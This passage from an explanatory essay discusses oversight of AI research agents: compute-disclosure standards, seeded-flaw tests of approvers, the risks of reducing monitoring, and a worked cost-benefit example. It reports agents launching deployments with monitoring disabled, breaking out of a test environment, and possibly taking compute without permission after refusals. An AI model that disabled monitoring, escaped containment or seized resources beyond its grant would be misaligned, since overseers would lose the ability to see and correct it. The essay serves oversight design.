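The safeguards so far depend on a company applying them to itself. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to see how much freedom research agents have. In a November 2026 report, they ask CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to set up a task force and quickly develop a reporting standard. Companies would report this information to the government, publish it in safety reports, or both.

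Among other things, they would disclose how much compute their agents can use without human approval, and what access the agents have to training runs and to the tests used to evaluate models. Pistillo and colleagues single out compute because it limits the number and size of experiments agents can run.

The standard would cover both single agents and groups of agents that can coordinate. Eight processors may look modest for one agent, but a hundred agents with eight each could together direct 800. Companies would also report how automated each type of task is and flag any line of research in which agents lead every task. A company-wide average could hide such a line of research among the many that people still direct.

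Sarma and colleagues find that AI companies don't systematically report how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments. Disclosure would let outsiders see whether the amount is growing. But the figures could reveal commercial plans, which is a reason to give some of them to governments in confidence. They would also be hard to verify. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check on the compute allocated to safety was dropped partway through METR's assessment of Anthropic.

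The definition also doesn't require human approval to involve any judgement. If an engineer approves every experiment without reading it, the company can truthfully report that its agents have no discretionary compute, but the figure would be uninformative.

### Testing the people who approve

In a seeded-flaw test, testers mix deliberately faulty items with real ones and count how many of the faulty ones reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose two such tests. One would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across agents' activity and measure the share that both automated monitors and people miss. The other would give flawed agent proposals to the people who make reserved decisions and measure how many they override.

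Airports and clinical laboratories in the United States already do something similar. The Transportation Security Administration adds fake images of weapons to screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to analyze samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory doesn't, and they face sanctions if they don't take part.

Apollo Research has run such tests on the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable published test of the human reviewers behind companies' monitors. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, used paid testers in an artificial setting.

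The test has to count both the flaws that approvers catch and the sound proposals they reject, since someone who refuses everything catches every flaw. Small samples also make the measured catch rate imprecise. If an approver rejects 6 of 10 flawed proposals, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. With 60 of 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%. Few people will ever see a hundred large requests, so a company would probably have to pool results from many approvers.

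At an hour each, a hundred flawed proposals would take a hundred hours of skilled people's time, and the company would have to make sure none took effect. The results could also be too favorable. Pistillo and colleagues note that people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Flaws invented by colleagues may also be easier to spot than those in a capable agent's work.

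### A stricter standard for less monitoring

If the team gives an agent too many processors, monitoring may reveal the mistake and the team can take them back. But if the team mistakenly reduces monitoring, it also loses some of its ability to discover the mistake. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

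The other safeguards also depend on monitoring. Suppose an agent causes ten problems a month and the team detects eight. If the team halves its monitoring and detects four, the agent's record seems to improve even though its behaviour hasn't changed. A trial of lighter monitoring can therefore succeed simply because the team detects fewer problems. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, which used invented rates, a request for less monitoring was also much stronger evidence of hidden aims than a request for compute. Agents have sometimes reduced monitoring without permission. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

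There are also good reasons to remove some checks. Monitoring uses compute, and false alarms take up reviewers' attention. If a reviewer has ten hours a week and spends eight on an alarm that has never found a real problem, removing the alarm could improve oversight by freeing those hours to review riskier work. A rule that makes every reduction in monitoring difficult would let useless checks accumulate. An agent that triggers the alarm every day may be the first to notice that it doesn't work, but if overseers treat agents as suspicious for reporting such problems, honest agents may learn not to report them. Teams might also get around a strict rule by describing less monitoring as more autonomy or as a technical change.

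A stricter standard still seems justified, provided that it protects the ability to detect problems rather than the number of checks. A team that wanted to drop a check could first plant flaws and see whether the remaining checks catch as many. It could also run the old and new arrangements together for a month and compare what they find. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's output would then decide. All this would temporarily add monitoring work, and planted flaws cover only problems that somebody has thought of.

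Keeping complete records would reduce the risk further. If the company stores every log, even when people read fewer of them, a reviewer who later becomes suspicious can still check the evidence, which would be impossible if the agent had stopped recording its work.

### Working through the request

The engineer's team can now consider the two parts of the request one at a time, starting with the processors. All the values here are invented. Suppose a processor costs $50 a day, and getting the result a day earlier is worth $20,000. With the daily review in place, the chance of a serious mistake or misuse is 1%, and either would cost $300,000 for every 64 processors the agent holds. The expected harm is therefore $3,000 per 64 processors.

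The table compares larger grants with the present 64 processors, assuming that output grows with the square root of compute.

| Processors | Days needed | Value of time saved | Extra compute | Extra expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 19.8 | $164,000 | $37,000 | $3,000 | $124,000 |
| 256 | 14.0 | $280,000 | $90,000 | $9,000 | $181,000 |
| 512 | 9.9 | $362,000 | $164,000 | $21,000 | $177,000 |

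Deciding might take two people half a day, which would cost about $1,200 whichever grant they choose. On these figures, 256 processors are slightly better than 512, because the second 256 save only four more days and use nearly 1,500 more processor-days. If each day saved were worth $30,000, 512 would be better. The agent estimated that 512 processors would save 24.5 days with no extra compute, which would give a net benefit of $469,000. That is more than two and a half times the table's figure for the same grant.

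Suppose the team chooses 256 processors. Over 14 days, ending the daily review would save the agent 14 hours of waiting, worth about $11,700, and the engineer 14 hours of work, worth $2,100 at $150 an hour, for a total of about $14,000. Suppose also that the chance of a serious problem would rise from 1% to 3% without the review, and that such a problem would cost $1.2 million with 256 processors. The extra expected harm would be $24,000, which is more than the savings, so the team should keep the review.

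With only 64 processors, the review would no longer save more than it costs. It would take 28 hours and cost about $27,500, but a serious problem would cost $300,000, so the review would prevent only $6,000 of expected harm. Granting more processors makes the review more valuable, so the overseer has to decide on the compute first. These figures understate the case for keeping the review because they leave out what the team learns from the daily records, such as whether the compute grant was a mistake.

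The result also depends on what share of problems the engineer catches. A fall from 3% to 1% means the review catches two thirds of them. With 256 processors, the review is worthwhile if it catches at least 38%. A seeded-flaw test could measure the actual rate. If the rate were 15%, the team would have reason to try improving the review before dropping it, for example by giving the engineer better summaries or more time.

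The team may be able to keep both speed and monitoring, because most of the review's cost comes from the agent waiting while the engineer reads. If the agent keeps working during that hour, the cost falls to $2,100, and at worst a problem runs for an hour longer. A sensible reply would be to lend 256 processors for two weeks, treat the first four days as a trial, and keep the daily review without pausing the agent.

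### Whether review cancels the gain in speed

Careful review of a large grant is unlikely to remove the benefit of using agents, because the agent can keep working while it waits. Suppose a project would take 28 days on 64 processors and 14 days on 256. If the team takes two days to decide, the agent completes two of the 28 days of work in that time. The other 26 take 13 days on 256 processors, so the project takes 15 days, one more than if the team had approved the request immediately.

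Reviewing a small request could easily take as much time as granting it would save, so the amount of scrutiny should grow with the possible harm. Many requests at once are also a problem, even if each deserves attention. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags from monitors and people could review only about 50 a week, clearing them could take years. Large requests could form a similar queue at a company with tens of thousands of agents. The company could hire more reviewers, let agents hold fewer standing grants, or accept less scrutiny.

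Some lost speed may be worth accepting. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. By that standard, a review is working as intended when it delays a project until people have good grounds for confidence. In a Hyperdimensional essay, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity worries that fear of self-improving AI will lead to policies that ignore the benefits of faster progress. The same essay also says that humans should stay in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". Few would dispute that principle, but it doesn't settle how long the review of a given request should take. Reviews will also be harder to sustain at a company whose rivals skip them.

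### Whether refusals teach agents to take

If overseers often refuse, agents might learn that asking is useless and take what they want. A calculation shows how training could have this effect. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing with extra compute and 6 for finishing without it. Asking delays the work, which loses the agent half a point. An agent that takes compute without permission earns 10 points if nobody notices and loses 10 if somebody does.

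If overseers approve half of all requests, asking earns 7.5 points on average, and taking earns more only if the chance of detection is below 12.5%. If overseers approve one request in ten, asking earns 5.9 points, slightly less than the 6 points for staying within the limit without asking. Taking is then the best choice if the chance of detection is below 20%. Frequent refusals could therefore teach some agents to take, and others to stop asking and accept the limit. Better detection discourages taking at either approval rate, which is another reason not to reduce monitoring.

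The effect requires the agent to learn from refusals. An agent that keeps notes might do so during a project, and new models could do so if a developer trains them on records of past projects. Direct evidence is lacking, but related cases give some reason for concern. Christiano argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Refusing an open request isn't a penalty for cheating, though, and a developer can make the difference clear in training. Agents also take access without first being refused it. National Law Review points out that in the Hugging Face incident, no agent alerted a researcher before the agents broke out of their test environment.

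Approving bad requests to keep agents honest would be a poor solution. An agent that would take the processors after a refusal could also misuse them after an approval, so the overseer has reason to give it less. A developer could instead reward reasonable requests whether or not they are approved. One extra point for asking would raise the value of asking in the second case from 5.9 to 6.9, making it better than silence again. Taking the processors without permission would then be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were below 15.5%. The developer could also judge an agent's results against the budget it had, so that a refusal doesn't lower its score. If the reward for asking is too large, agents will request resources they don't need, and overseers will have less time for each request.
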